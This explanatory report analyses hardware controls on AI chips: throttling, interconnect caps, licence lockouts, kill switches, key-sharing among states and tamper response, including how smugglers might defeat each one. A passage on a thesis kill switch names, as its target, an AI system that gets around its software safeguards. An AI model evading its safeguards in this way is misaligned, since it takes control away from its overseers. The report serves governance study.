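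The 8,000 chips in the Russian deal that Bloomberg reported cost about $37,500 each. At that price, a thousand chips running at full speed would cost $37.5 million. To match them, an owner would need 5,000 chips throttled by 80%, at about $188 million, or 100,000 chips throttled by 99%, at $3.75 billion. A state or a large company might well pay $188 million. Using the chips throttled by 99% would mean buying, housing and powering as many chips as one of the world's largest AI clusters contains, and a smuggler would have to do it unnoticed.

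An owner can also wait out the slowdown. A training run that normally takes 30 days would take 150 days after an 80% cut, and more than eight years after a 99% cut. This delay makes throttling a useful supplement to an investigation. During a six-month investigation, 10,000 diverted chips could complete 44 million chip-hours of work at full speed, but only the equivalent of about 9 million after an 80% cut, or less than half a million after a 99% cut.

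Throttling offers much less protection against small uses. If a chip normally generates 100 tokens a second for one user, it still generates 20 after an 80% cut, which is faster than most people read. At 1% of normal speed, a 500-token answer takes about eight minutes instead of five seconds, but the answer is the same. The user could switch to a smaller model to regain some speed. Ma and colleagues would count that as a success, because the smaller model is less capable.

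The chip counts understate how many chips the owner would need, because they assume that the work divides perfectly. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time exchanging data, so five times as many chips usually do less than five times the work. A cap on the links between them would widen the gap.

The arithmetic also depends on every chip having slowed down. When a large model is trained, all the chips usually finish one step before any of them starts the next, so a single chip at one-fifth speed can hold thousands of others to roughly the same pace until the operator finds and removes it. This does no extra harm to a smuggler whose chips have all lost their licences, but it could leave an honest operator with one failed check much worse off. That operator might even prefer that the chip had stopped, because a stopped chip is easier to find than a slow one.

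### Slowdowns already on sale

Nvidia already slows down virtual GPUs that lack a licence, although it does so in software and for commercial reasons. A virtual GPU is all or part of a physical chip that a virtual machine uses as its own. The virtual machine borrows a licence from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine that fails to obtain a licence still starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software caps its graphics at 15 frames a second and slows any program that uses CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing, including AI. After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working. An earlier scheme for the company's Tesla M6 and M60 chips, described in Nvidia's *GRID Licensing User Guide*, limited an unlicensed virtual GPU to 3 frames a second from the start.

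Nvidia's *Licensing*, a page of technical documentation whose worked example uses an H100, gives the rules for AI and other computing work. A machine that never obtains a licence runs normally for 20 minutes, then the software reduces its computing performance to an idle level. A machine that had a licence but has lost contact with the server keeps its full capability for seven days by default, though customers who run their own licence server can change that period. In both cases full capability returns as soon as the machine gets a valid licence, so a mistake delays the customer's work but does not permanently disable the hardware.

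This is close to RAND's fallback and runs on the same hardware that export controls cover. Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent, is less similar because it locks extra functions rather than slowing work the processor could already do.

Nvidia's scheme is much easier to defeat than a governed chip's would need to be. Its timer starts when the virtual machine does, whereas a governed chip's meter has to keep its count through a restart. For some uses Nvidia relies on the customer's contract alone, and its status tool then reports the product as licensed even without a licence. Nvidia can tolerate these weaknesses because it loses only a fee when a customer is unlicensed. A government that wanted to slow a smuggled chip would need to put both the licence check and the throttle where the owner could not rewrite them.

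## What does limiting the links between chips prevent?

An owner can make up for throttled chips by adding more of them, but only if the chips can share their work. An interconnect cap restricts that sharing, so a training run across thousands of chips can spend most of its time waiting for data.

### Why large training runs need fast links

In each step of a training run, the model processes a batch of text, and the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. To train faster, developers put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips, and each group processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so the copies are still identical when the next step starts. The gradient has one number for every weight, so each group must send and receive about as much data as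 the whole model contains, usually at every step.

The chips within a group depend on each other even more. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight, its gradient and some running averages. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which is the memory of 14 H100s. Those chips pass each other intermediate results many times in every training step.

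US regulators have already used network speed to identify large training clusters. Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on cloud providers with very powerful clusters, and Ansari notes that one of the criteria was networking above 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second.

### The fixed set

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited proposals for chips that it could exempt from some export controls because nobody could combine them in large numbers to train powerful models. Its example was a product containing a set of up to 256 accelerators, with fast links inside the set but a limit of 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) in at least one direction between the set and anything outside it. Restricting one direction is enough, because sets that average their gradients have to both send and receive. Each device would identify itself to the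 others by signing with a private key held in tamperproof hardware. BIS expected such a product to allow training at a small or medium scale.

Three months later, Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a similar design called a "fixed set". In Ansari's account, a chip would communicate at full speed with a pre-authorised group, or pod, and slowly with everything else. The H100's NVLink connections already provide the fast links, but the limit on other connections does not exist yet. Ansari traces the 1 GB/s figure through CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* to the BIS request.

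Other versions make the limit adjustable. O'Gara and colleagues describe one without predefined pods that caps the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the exporter could update the settings, so regulators would not have to keep one rule for a whole generation of hardware. Exporters could use a cap instead of a ban, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that limits on networking could ease some of the trade-offs of denying countries chips altogether.

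*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the most specific target for the slowdown. It proposes limiting the links between pods so that large-scale training would take perhaps 100 times longer, while text could still pass quickly into and out of a finished model.

### An illustrative run on 4,096 chips

Suppose 16 pods of 256 chips train a model with 70 billion weights. At 2 bytes per number, its gradient is 140 GB. Each step takes one second to compute, and the run takes 4 million steps, or 46 days of computing. For simplicity, the example assumes that each pod transfers 140 GB per exchange and that the chips wait while the data moves. The fastest connection in the table, 900 GB/s, is Nvidia's quoted total speed for an H100's NVLink connections, counting both directions.

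| Connection from each pod | Time for one exchange | Length of run, exchanging every step | Length of run, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 GB/s link | 140 seconds | 18 years | 59 days |
| 256 links of 1 GB/s in parallel | 0.55 seconds | 72 days | 46 days |
| 900 GB/s | 0.16 seconds | 54 days | 46 days |

The cap's effect depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole set. BIS applied its limit to the product or set, so all 256 chips would share 1 GB/s. If a rule allowed 1 GB/s per chip, the run would take 72 days instead of 18 years, and the cap would achieve very little. Real times would differ, because common averaging methods move nearly twice as much data, which adds time, but chips can often keep computing during a transfer, which saves time.

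No operator would wait 18 years, because a single pod could finish the run alone in about two. The cap can therefore slow a run by a factor no greater than the number of pods, which is 16 here. A hundredfold slowdown is only possible for a developer who would otherwise have used at least 100 pods, or 25,600 chips. A smuggler with 1,000 chips in complete pods would be slowed by a factor of four at most.

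### Training with less communication

The main objection to the cap is that developers are learning to train with far fewer exchanges. In low-communication training, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging data with the others. The pods then average the changes in their weights and continue from the result. If they do this once every 500 steps, the 140-second transfer adds an average of only 0.28 seconds per step. The cap then adds 13 days to the operator's training run.

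This calculation assumes that the model learns as much from 500 separate steps as from 500 coordinated ones, which may not be true because the copies diverge between exchanges. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites research from Google DeepMind that achieved comparable performance with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. With a hundredth of the traffic, the example run would take 111 days on the shared 1 GB/s link.

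Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Such connections are usually slower than 1 GB/s, so BIS's cap would probably not have hindered those runs. The runs do not show that hundreds of pods could train a frontier model this way, but a limit of 1 GB/s between pods of 256 chips still looks more likely to delay a capable developer by weeks or months than to stop one.

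An authoriser could respond by lowering the cap. It would have to limit each pod to 2 megabytes a second to bring back a wait of 140 seconds per step when the pods exchange every 500 steps. That rate is still enough for text, at about half a million tokens a second with 4 bytes per token. But loading a 140 GB model into the pod would take 19 hours, and one stream of high-resolution video could use up the whole allowance.

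A bandwidth cap could hinder scientific computing more than AI. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere among many chips, and each chip needs its neighbours' latest results before it can compute the next moment. The simulation cannot skip 500 exchanges and average the results later. AI developers might therefore adapt to a cap that still obstructed scientists. In April 2026 Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. Any such limit would also need revising regularly as training methods improve.

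The size of the pod may matter more than the speed of its outside link, because in the method described above every pod has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, 256 H100s have enough memory for about 1.3 trillion weights, eight for 40 billion, and one for 5 billion. Developers can raise these limits by storing numbers less precisely or moving some of them to the host computer's memory, but not just by exchanging data less often.

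Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that a developer could split a run into smaller tasks that each obey the cluster limit. They recommend using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing, which a metered licence could do.

### The cap as a fallback

Most of these proposals treat the cap as permanent. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga, is an exception. It drafts an export rule under which a company in certain countries could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without an export licence if the chips had approved security features, but only 200 if they did not. One qualifying feature would make a chip much less useful for training, for example by revoking its operating licence and narrowing its links, especially if somebody moved it to a forbidden destination.

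A link limit used only as a fallback restrains fewer buyers than a permanent cap, which applies to everyone, including a buyer who passes every check and then trains a forbidden model. The fallback does nothing about that buyer, and it is only as reliable as the check that triggers it. Its advantage is that customers whose chips pass can build clusters of any size. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues for this kind of control in general, on the grounds that static limits are no use when people want to run frontier models on the same chips.

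A fallback is also harder to build than a permanent cap. To impose a permanent cap, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that data centres could install low-capacity cables or physically separate their pods, and that inspectors could check the cables. They also cite an estimate that fixed sets need less than a year of further research. But cables offer no protection once a smuggler has the chips, because the smuggler can replace them. The fallback therefore has to be inside the chip, and Ansari rates networking limits of that kind as speculative. It also has to cover every route out of the chip. If a design capped an H100's NVLink connections but left its link to the host computer at about 60 GB/s, the 140 GB gradient could leave in a little over two seconds.

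The designer then has to decide whether a chip that fails its check keeps its fast links to the rest of its pod. If it does, a smuggler who diverts 10,000 chips in complete sets still has 39 working pods. If every link drops to 1 GB/s, the smuggler has 10,000 nearly isolated chips, none of which has enough memory to train a 70-billion-weight model alone. Splitting the model across those slow links might still be possible, but much less efficient. Few customers would buy a chip permanently capped at that speed, but the cap is more acceptable as a fallback that lasts only until the owner renews the licence or the chip passes its check.

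How much a mistaken cap harms an honest operator depends on the work. If the timing servers failed for a day and the chips at the cloud company near the border dropped to 1 GB/s on every link, customers with single-chip jobs would probably notice no difference once their data had loaded. A large training run would nearly stop, but the company could copy the 80 GB in each chip's memory to storage in 80 seconds and use the chips for smaller jobs in the meantime. If only one chip failed its check, it could hold up the whole run until the company replaced it, as a throttled chip would.

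### Running a finished model

A cap does very little to prevent inference. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes 140 GB, so it fits on two H100s. An operator can serve more users by running more copies, which don't need to communicate with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that small enough pods would also limit inference on especially large models. Limiting that inference would probably take a much lower cap than 1 GB/s, even if the cap applied to every link.

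An operator can place a model's layers on several chips in sequence, so that each chip passes only one set of intermediate numbers per token to the next. In Llama-3-70B, that set contains 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. A 1 GB/s link could carry about 60,000 such sets a second. Each transfer between chips would add some delay to a reply, but the link would have ample bandwidth for many users at once.

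Some training also consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Separate pods could generate these attempts, send back the text and collect updated weights from time to time. Each transfer of weights would take 140 seconds at 1 GB/s for the 70-billion-weight model. Limiting the links would hinder a smuggler even less if they only wanted to run an existing model or adapt one on a few chips. A response has to restrict the chip's own computing to hinder that smuggler.

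## How does a chip lock itself, and who can make it do so?

Unlike an interconnect cap, a lockout would also stop a smuggler who only wants to run a finished model. James Petrie has published two designs for a lockout, neither of which has been implemented. The first would be added to existing chips by a firmware update, and the second would need new chips with the lock built into their circuits.

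### A lock that arrives as a firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the simplest lock that Petrie thought a chipmaker could release quickly. Each licence permits a set number of clock cycles. His sample licence permits 10¹⁵, which would last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

After secure boot, the firmware searches the chip's memory for a valid, unused licence. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence's number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and lets the chip run normally. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware searches for another licence. If there is none, the chip sends an error message requesting more licences and does no computing until one arrives. An owner could load several licences in advance, so that work continues when one runs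 out.

The design depends on three security features. The first is firmware verification, which secure boot provides. An owner could still load an older version that the chipmaker signed before the lock existed, so the chip also needs rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest version the chip will accept. The third is memory that the owner cannot rewrite. It stores the record of used licences, and an owner who could erase that record could use the same licence forever. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists the first two features, and rollback protection needs some such memory. Petrie infers that the H100 has all three, but he could not tell how much of the memory is free.

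The number of licences a chip can accept could determine how practical the lock is. The protected memory would probably be a bank of electronic fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 60 spare fuses can accept 60 licences in its lifetime, enough for five years of monthly renewals but little more than a year of weekly ones.

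Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but the minimal design discards whatever remains of a licence when the chip loses power. An operator who restarts a chip the day after loading a month's licence loses almost a month of permission and has to burn another fuse. A chip that restarts often could run out of fuses long before it wears out. Keeping the rest of a licence through a power loss would require protected memory that the chip can rewrite.

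For chips without enough protected memory, Petrie suggests a different method. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator issues a licence by signing that request. An old licence never matches a new request, so the chip does not need to store a record of used licences. His second design uses the same idea.

Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He thought this would probably be simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining, as Nvidia did in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between types of workload. Getting the update onto chips already sold may be harder. A government could order owners to install it or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future export licences, and a chipmaker could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures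 work on owners who want to stay on good terms with the regulator or the chipmaker, but a smuggler who already has the chips has no reason to install the update.

The firmware version is also open to physical attack, though Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The chipmaker's signing key gives its holder more power over the lock than the regulator's does, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. Anyone who can sign new firmware can replace that key or remove the lock.

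### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the lock into the circuits and repeats it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, or security block, does one simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or sending packets of data left or right. Every block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It then goes through these steps:

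1. The block generates a random 128-bit number for one-time use, known as a nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. The block confirms that the licence matches its nonce and that the signature matches the authoriser's public key, which is part of the circuit.
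5. If both match, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs, and halts its piece of the chip's logic when the allowance reaches zero.

An owner could reuse an old licence only if a block generated the same nonce again. Petrie puts the chance of a match at about one in 10²⁵, even after a million chips have used licences for five years.

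Thousands of blocks are harder to defeat than a single lock because an attacker has to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the useful circuits beside them. Petrie would put the blocks and those circuits as close together as possible to make that risky. The attacker might instead look for parts of the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to check that every route for data passes through several blocks.

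In the main version, the chip stores no secret, because it needs only a public key to check a signature. This key is fixed in the circuit, so nobody can change it with a firmware update. That closes the gap in the 2024 design, but it makes the choice of authoriser permanent. If a thief copied the authoriser's private key, or a later treaty appointed a different authoriser, chips already in use would still accept licences signed with the old key.

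The circuits are small. Petrie cites a signature checker that needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and allows about 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A chip could mix several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one kind of cryptography would not unlock every block. In one variant that uses no cryptography, the authoriser and the block share a long list of secret bits, and a valid licence must contain the particular bits that the block specifies.

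These figures come from adding up published circuit sizes. Ansari calls the proposal the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch, but nobody has yet shown that the blocks work together in an accelerator. Petrie expects that fitting thousands of them onto a chip could complicate its physical design, and acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work. His main goal is to stop a well-funded private group, such as a secret $1 billion project, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He considers it more ambitious to defend against a state that openly attacks chips in its possession.

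The nonces could also create a security risk in clusters that operators keep off outside networks. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a security officer could not tell by inspecting the nonces whether they concealed part of a secret model. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes at each renewal, enough for about 600 nonces. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need to send 160 kilobytes, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips would send 16 gigabytes.

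### A lock that waits for a signal

Petrie's two locks are dead man's switches, which stop the chip unless permission keeps arriving. He chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place, as a smuggled chip may well be. With these locks, such a chip would still stop once its last licence ran out.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), takes the opposite approach, in which the chip runs until a trusted monitor outside it sends a command to stop or slow down. A small module on the chip watches data on its way to main memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the AI model. When a 64-byte command appears there, the module uses a secret key stored on the chip to confirm that the command is genuine, and checks a counter to reject copies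 of old commands.

Forzani wrote the module in the code chip designers use to describe circuits and tested it with two small processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module recognised genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and switched the lock on and off correctly. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at an A100's speed. The module would take up less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area. A millionth of an H100 holds about 80,000 transistors, enough for two of Petrie's security blocks.

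Forzani's lock has therefore had more testing than Petrie's, though on much simpler processors than an H100. It also solves an easier problem. It is meant to stop an AI system that gets around its software safeguards, so the data centre's operator presumably wants the command to get through, whereas a smuggler would want to block it.

Delivering the command is awkward even with a willing operator. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary sentences that the model would process, but found that statistical analysis could pick out those sentences and that the decoding looked different from normal use of the chip.

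| | Firmware lock (2024) | Embedded lock (2025) | Signal-triggered lock (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If no message arrives | Chip stops when its stored licences run out | Chip stops when its allowance runs out | Chip keeps running |
| Key on the chip | Regulator's public key, in the firmware | Authoriser's public key, in the circuits | A secret key |
| What a thief could do with the signing or command key | Unlock chips | Unlock chips | Lock or unlock chips |
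| How to restore a locked chip | Load an unused licence | Supply a new licence to each block | Send another command |
| Evidence | Paper design | Paper design | Circuit code tested with two small processor designs |

### Unlocking a locked chip

A chip with the firmware lock is easy to restore. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identifier, by email if necessary, and the regulator signs a new licence. The chipmaker's servers could deliver the licence, or someone could carry it into an isolated data centre. The regulator can also prepare licences in advance, because their contents don't depend on what the chip is doing at the time. A chip that has burned all its spare fuses could not be restored this way, because it would have no way to record another licence.

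The embedded lock needs new licences from the authoriser after every restart. Each block discards its allowance when it loses power and generates a new nonce when it starts again, so a licence the owner saved before the restart no longer works. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, restarting the 4,096 chips in the earlier training example would take about 41 million licences.

Petrie assumes a million chips and two licences per block each day. With 10,000 blocks in every chip, the authoriser would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second. Officials could not consider requests at that rate, so they would have to draw up a list of approved owners or chips and leave the signing to automated servers. A later design might let one signature cover many blocks, but officials would still use a list to decide who may compute.

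An owner can renew early, because each new licence adds to the allowance. If the owner does not, the busiest blocks will run out first, and the chip will begin to fail while other blocks still have permission left. Petrie does not describe an orderly shutdown, so a careful operator would save work before then. Suppose the cloud company near the border filed its renewal two days late. Its chips would stop until the new licences restarted them, and its customers would lose two days and any unsaved work. A failure of the authoriser's system or keys would make the company wait even if it had filed on time.

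Forzani's lock opens when the monitor sends another valid command. None of the three designs damages the chip, though Ansari mentions a proposed extension of Petrie's approach that would permanently disable a chip after a break-in.

### The kill-switch objection

All of these designs let someone other than the owner decide whether the owner's computer works. The best-known dispute about this concerned a chip whose maker said it had no such lock.

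On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, one of its less advanced AI chips. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies "are already mature". It demanded an explanation with supporting proof, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

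Nvidia responded to suspicions of this kind in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denies that its chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should. It says kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create "single points of failure". It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealership "keeps a remote control for the parking brake" in case it decides that the owner should not be driving.

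Nvidia's statement also mentions the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association makes the commercial version of the argument. Its president, John Neuffer, wrote in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The Act he was opposing would have chips report their location but would leave them running. Customers who mistrust such a chip would presumably trust one with a lock even less.

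Nvidia and the association have sales to protect, but that does not make them wrong. Nvidia lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that contain its processors, but these examples are less relevant because CNAS would put the mechanisms mainly on specialised data-centre chips. Nvidia also runs a licence server, and its virtual GPUs eventually stop doing AI work if the server does not respond. It would probably answer that its customers agreed to this and that the restriction is in software, since its statement accepts optional features under the user's control, such as remote wiping on a phone. It rejects permanent hardware controls that the owner cannot remove, and Petrie's embedded lock is a control of this kind.

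### Shared keys, audits and legal limits

Designers can do more about hackers than about any other part of the objection. Nvidia's warning applies best to Forzani's lock, because someone who obtained the command key could use it to shut down chips. In Petrie's designs, a thief with a stolen key could only issue licences, which would defeat the lock but would not stop anyone's chips. To stop chips, an attacker would have to destroy the authoriser's keys or cut off its service. Petrie recommends guarding against this with backup keys in several places and licences that last for days.

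Petrie would also make theft less useful by dividing control of the key among several independent parties, who would have to cooperate to sign a licence. A thief or a corrupt official at one of them could not sign one alone. Different batches of chips would use different keys, so a stolen key would unlock only one batch. The firmware paper suggests requiring, for example, two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign.

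The two designs differ from CNAS's on who should hold this power. CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences. Petrie argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that chipmakers probably should not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity from refusing. He would still let them distribute licences that a regulator had signed. But in the firmware version, the chipmaker could replace the regulator's key. Requiring signatures from several regulators therefore protects an owner only as long as the chipmaker's signing key is safe.

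Audits address the fear that a chip contains a hidden switch. CNAS responds to talk of "back doors" by saying that an operating licence requires neither secret monitoring nor an insecure way into the hardware. The buyer would know about the lock, and independent experts could examine its design. Petrie proposes that these experts also take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips to check that the factory followed the design.

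If 1% of the chips in a large shipment had a hidden change that photographs would reveal, inspectors would need to photograph about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. At the $37,500 a chip that the Russian buyers paid, that sample would cost about $11 million. If every chip had the change, a handful would be enough. The inspectors would also need the chipmaker's confidential design to compare with the photographs, and Nvidia might be reluctant to show it to a Chinese laboratory.

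An audit can show who can lock a chip, but not when they will do it. The law could limit when they may, as the clause on kill switches in the Chip Security Act attempts to do. CSIS reports that an early draft also prohibited features that disable a chip "without due process". But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the further mechanisms that officials would study under the bill could include a kill switch.

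Due process is also harder to apply to a dead man's switch than to an ordinary penalty. A regulator has to issue an order to close a factory, and the owner can challenge it in court before it takes effect, but stopping a chip with Petrie's lock only requires letting the licence lapse. To protect the owner, a law would have to require the authoriser to keep renewing the licence until a court or tribunal had heard the case. That rule would give the cloud company near the border a reasonable defence against an unfair official.

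### A state that fears being cut off

A foreign government is in a weaker position than that company, because it cannot count on American courts and may fear American policy itself. The natural answer seems to be to give it a share in the signing. Suppose nine governments control the licences for a group of chips, and six of them must sign each licence. Any six can unlock a chip, and any four can keep it locked by refusing to sign. In general, if *m* of *n* parties must sign, any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block a licence.

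Requiring more signatures makes it harder to license a dangerous project but easier to cut off an innocent state. If all nine had to sign, any one of them could stop any chip by refusing. No state could cut off another if one signature were enough, but each could license whatever it liked.

No threshold avoids this conflict. A state is safe from being cut off only if it and its dependable allies can supply enough signatures by themselves, and in that case they can also license a training run that the other governments want to prevent. Separate keys for each batch of chips would let the parties agree on different thresholds for different countries' chips, but each batch would still have the same conflict.

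The parties could write down in advance when a member may refuse to sign. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include licences of this kind in their proposal for a global "pause button" on AI training, separate setting rules from enforcement and verification. They point out that without clear rules nobody can say what counts as non-compliance. Written grounds would make an arbitrary refusal easier to recognise and condemn, which might deter governments that value the agreement, but the chips would still stay locked if a member refused.

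A reserve of licences would give a nervous state more practical protection. With a year's supply in storage, it would have a year to negotiate or find other chips after its partners stopped signing. A state that broke the agreement would have the same year, so Petrie wants regulators to ask for evidence that owners have used their old licences before issuing more. A reserve would work only with the firmware lock, because the embedded lock does not accept licences issued before its latest restart.

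Rivals might accept a system in which each needed the other's signature, because a government that cut off its rival could expect the same in return. This argument would be more convincing if both depended equally on the chips and on each other. The whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a few allied countries. CNAS counts this as an advantage, because only those countries would have to agree to put these mechanisms into every chip. For a government outside that group, however, it means other countries would build the lock and choose which keys open it.

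China's treatment of the H20 suggests how such a government might behave. By 12 August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the chip, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. Some of the notices may have gone out before Nvidia published its denial, and Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Still, the regulator summoned Nvidia on mere suspicion of a remote switch. An announced lock under partly foreign control would probably keep a chip out of Chinese government work altogether, though private companies might still buy it if they had no better choice.

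The objection is weaker if a government only wants to make stolen chips useless. It could hold the keys for its own country's chips and would need no foreign signature. A thief who took the chips abroad could not renew their licences. But this would not stop a government that wants to train a forbidden model itself.

States that want to restrain each other without giving each other remote control of their chips could agree to cut the power instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes operators unplugging a data centre, or only its AI chips, while outsiders confirm the shutdown through power use, thermal images, cameras or inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) includes a similar measure in its plan for an international agreement. The operator would power off any hardware whose activity inspectors cannot be confident about, and the inspectors would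 continuously verify that it stayed off.

No foreign official could then stop a chip from a distance, and neither side would have to trust a lock the other had designed. But *The Closing Window* (2026) treats powering chips off as a last resort, because it also ends the profitable use of finished models and so makes restraint much more costly. The host country could also reconnect the power and run the chips whenever it wanted, though the inspectors would notice.

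## When should a chip erase its keys or destroy itself?

A chip that inspectors have unplugged, or that has locked itself because its licence ran out, can be running again the next day. Some designs also include responses that are much harder to undo. If a sensor signals that somebody has opened the chip's enclosure, the chip would erase its keys or destroy its own circuits.

### Why tampering gets a harsher response

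When a licence expires, the circuits that check licences still work. The chip can stay locked for a year without the lock weakening, so the authoriser loses little by waiting for the owner's explanation. An intruder who opens the enclosure can reach those circuits and might reset the meter, disable the lock or copy the chip's private key. Later checks on that chip would then be worth very little. A reversible lockout might also fail, because it depends on circuits the intruder could have altered. The chip may get only one chance to respond, before the intruder reaches the circuits.

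Tamper evidence is damage that an inspector can see afterwards, such as a broken seal, so it is useful only if somebody inspects the device. Tamper response is an action that the device takes as soon as a sensor detects a breach. It needs no inspector, but that also means nobody checks whether the sensor was right.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains when each response is enough. It is the technical part of FlexHEG, a proposal that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. A FlexHEG accelerator would share a secure enclosure with a small processor that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules.

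Whether a chip should erase its keys or destroy itself depends on whether its owner is afraid of getting caught. Tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, because broken seals on many devices would expose an owner who cheats in secret. Petrie and Aarne's example of secret cheating is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to wrongly pass emissions tests.

A promise about what chips will do in future is harder to secure. A state that had openly abandoned a treaty could cut open every enclosure in front of the inspectors, who would learn nothing new from the broken seals. For such promises, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can get round the rules.

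Protecting a secret model also calls for an immediate response, since a thief may need to open only one chip to steal the weights. Erasing the data and keys is enough here, as long as the operator finds out and stops using the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, and the operator could investigate any accelerator that fails to send one.

### How an enclosure could disable a chip

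FlexHEG's enclosure could have a fine conductor running through its walls, with a sensor that continuously checks it for cuts. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery would keep all the sensors working while the chip is unplugged.

The enclosure could also provide a key without a battery by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that works out a secret key from tiny random differences in hardware, so the chip doesn't have to store it. If that hardware is the enclosure wall, cutting the wall changes what the circuit measures, and it can no longer work out the key. But working out the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using both.

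Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe three ways to disable an accelerator permanently. The most thorough uses antifuses, which are tiny open connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A designer would scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), an earlier version of the proposal, would connect them to essential parts such as the multiplication circuits, which would stop working once the antifuses closed. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy, so cutting the power would not prevent this.

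Antifuses have to be part of the chip's design from the start. Large capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip would be easier to add to an existing product. The third and more experimental method is to ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the chip's surface. Petrie and colleagues warn that this could complicate manufacturing and might be dangerous if badly designed.

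All three methods are proposals, and FlexHEG's development plan starts with tamper evidence. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods, such as seals, locks and cameras, to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. They aim for something operators could deploy within one to three years. They propose a separate project for an enclosure that could resist an openly hostile state.

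### Data keys, identity keys and fuses

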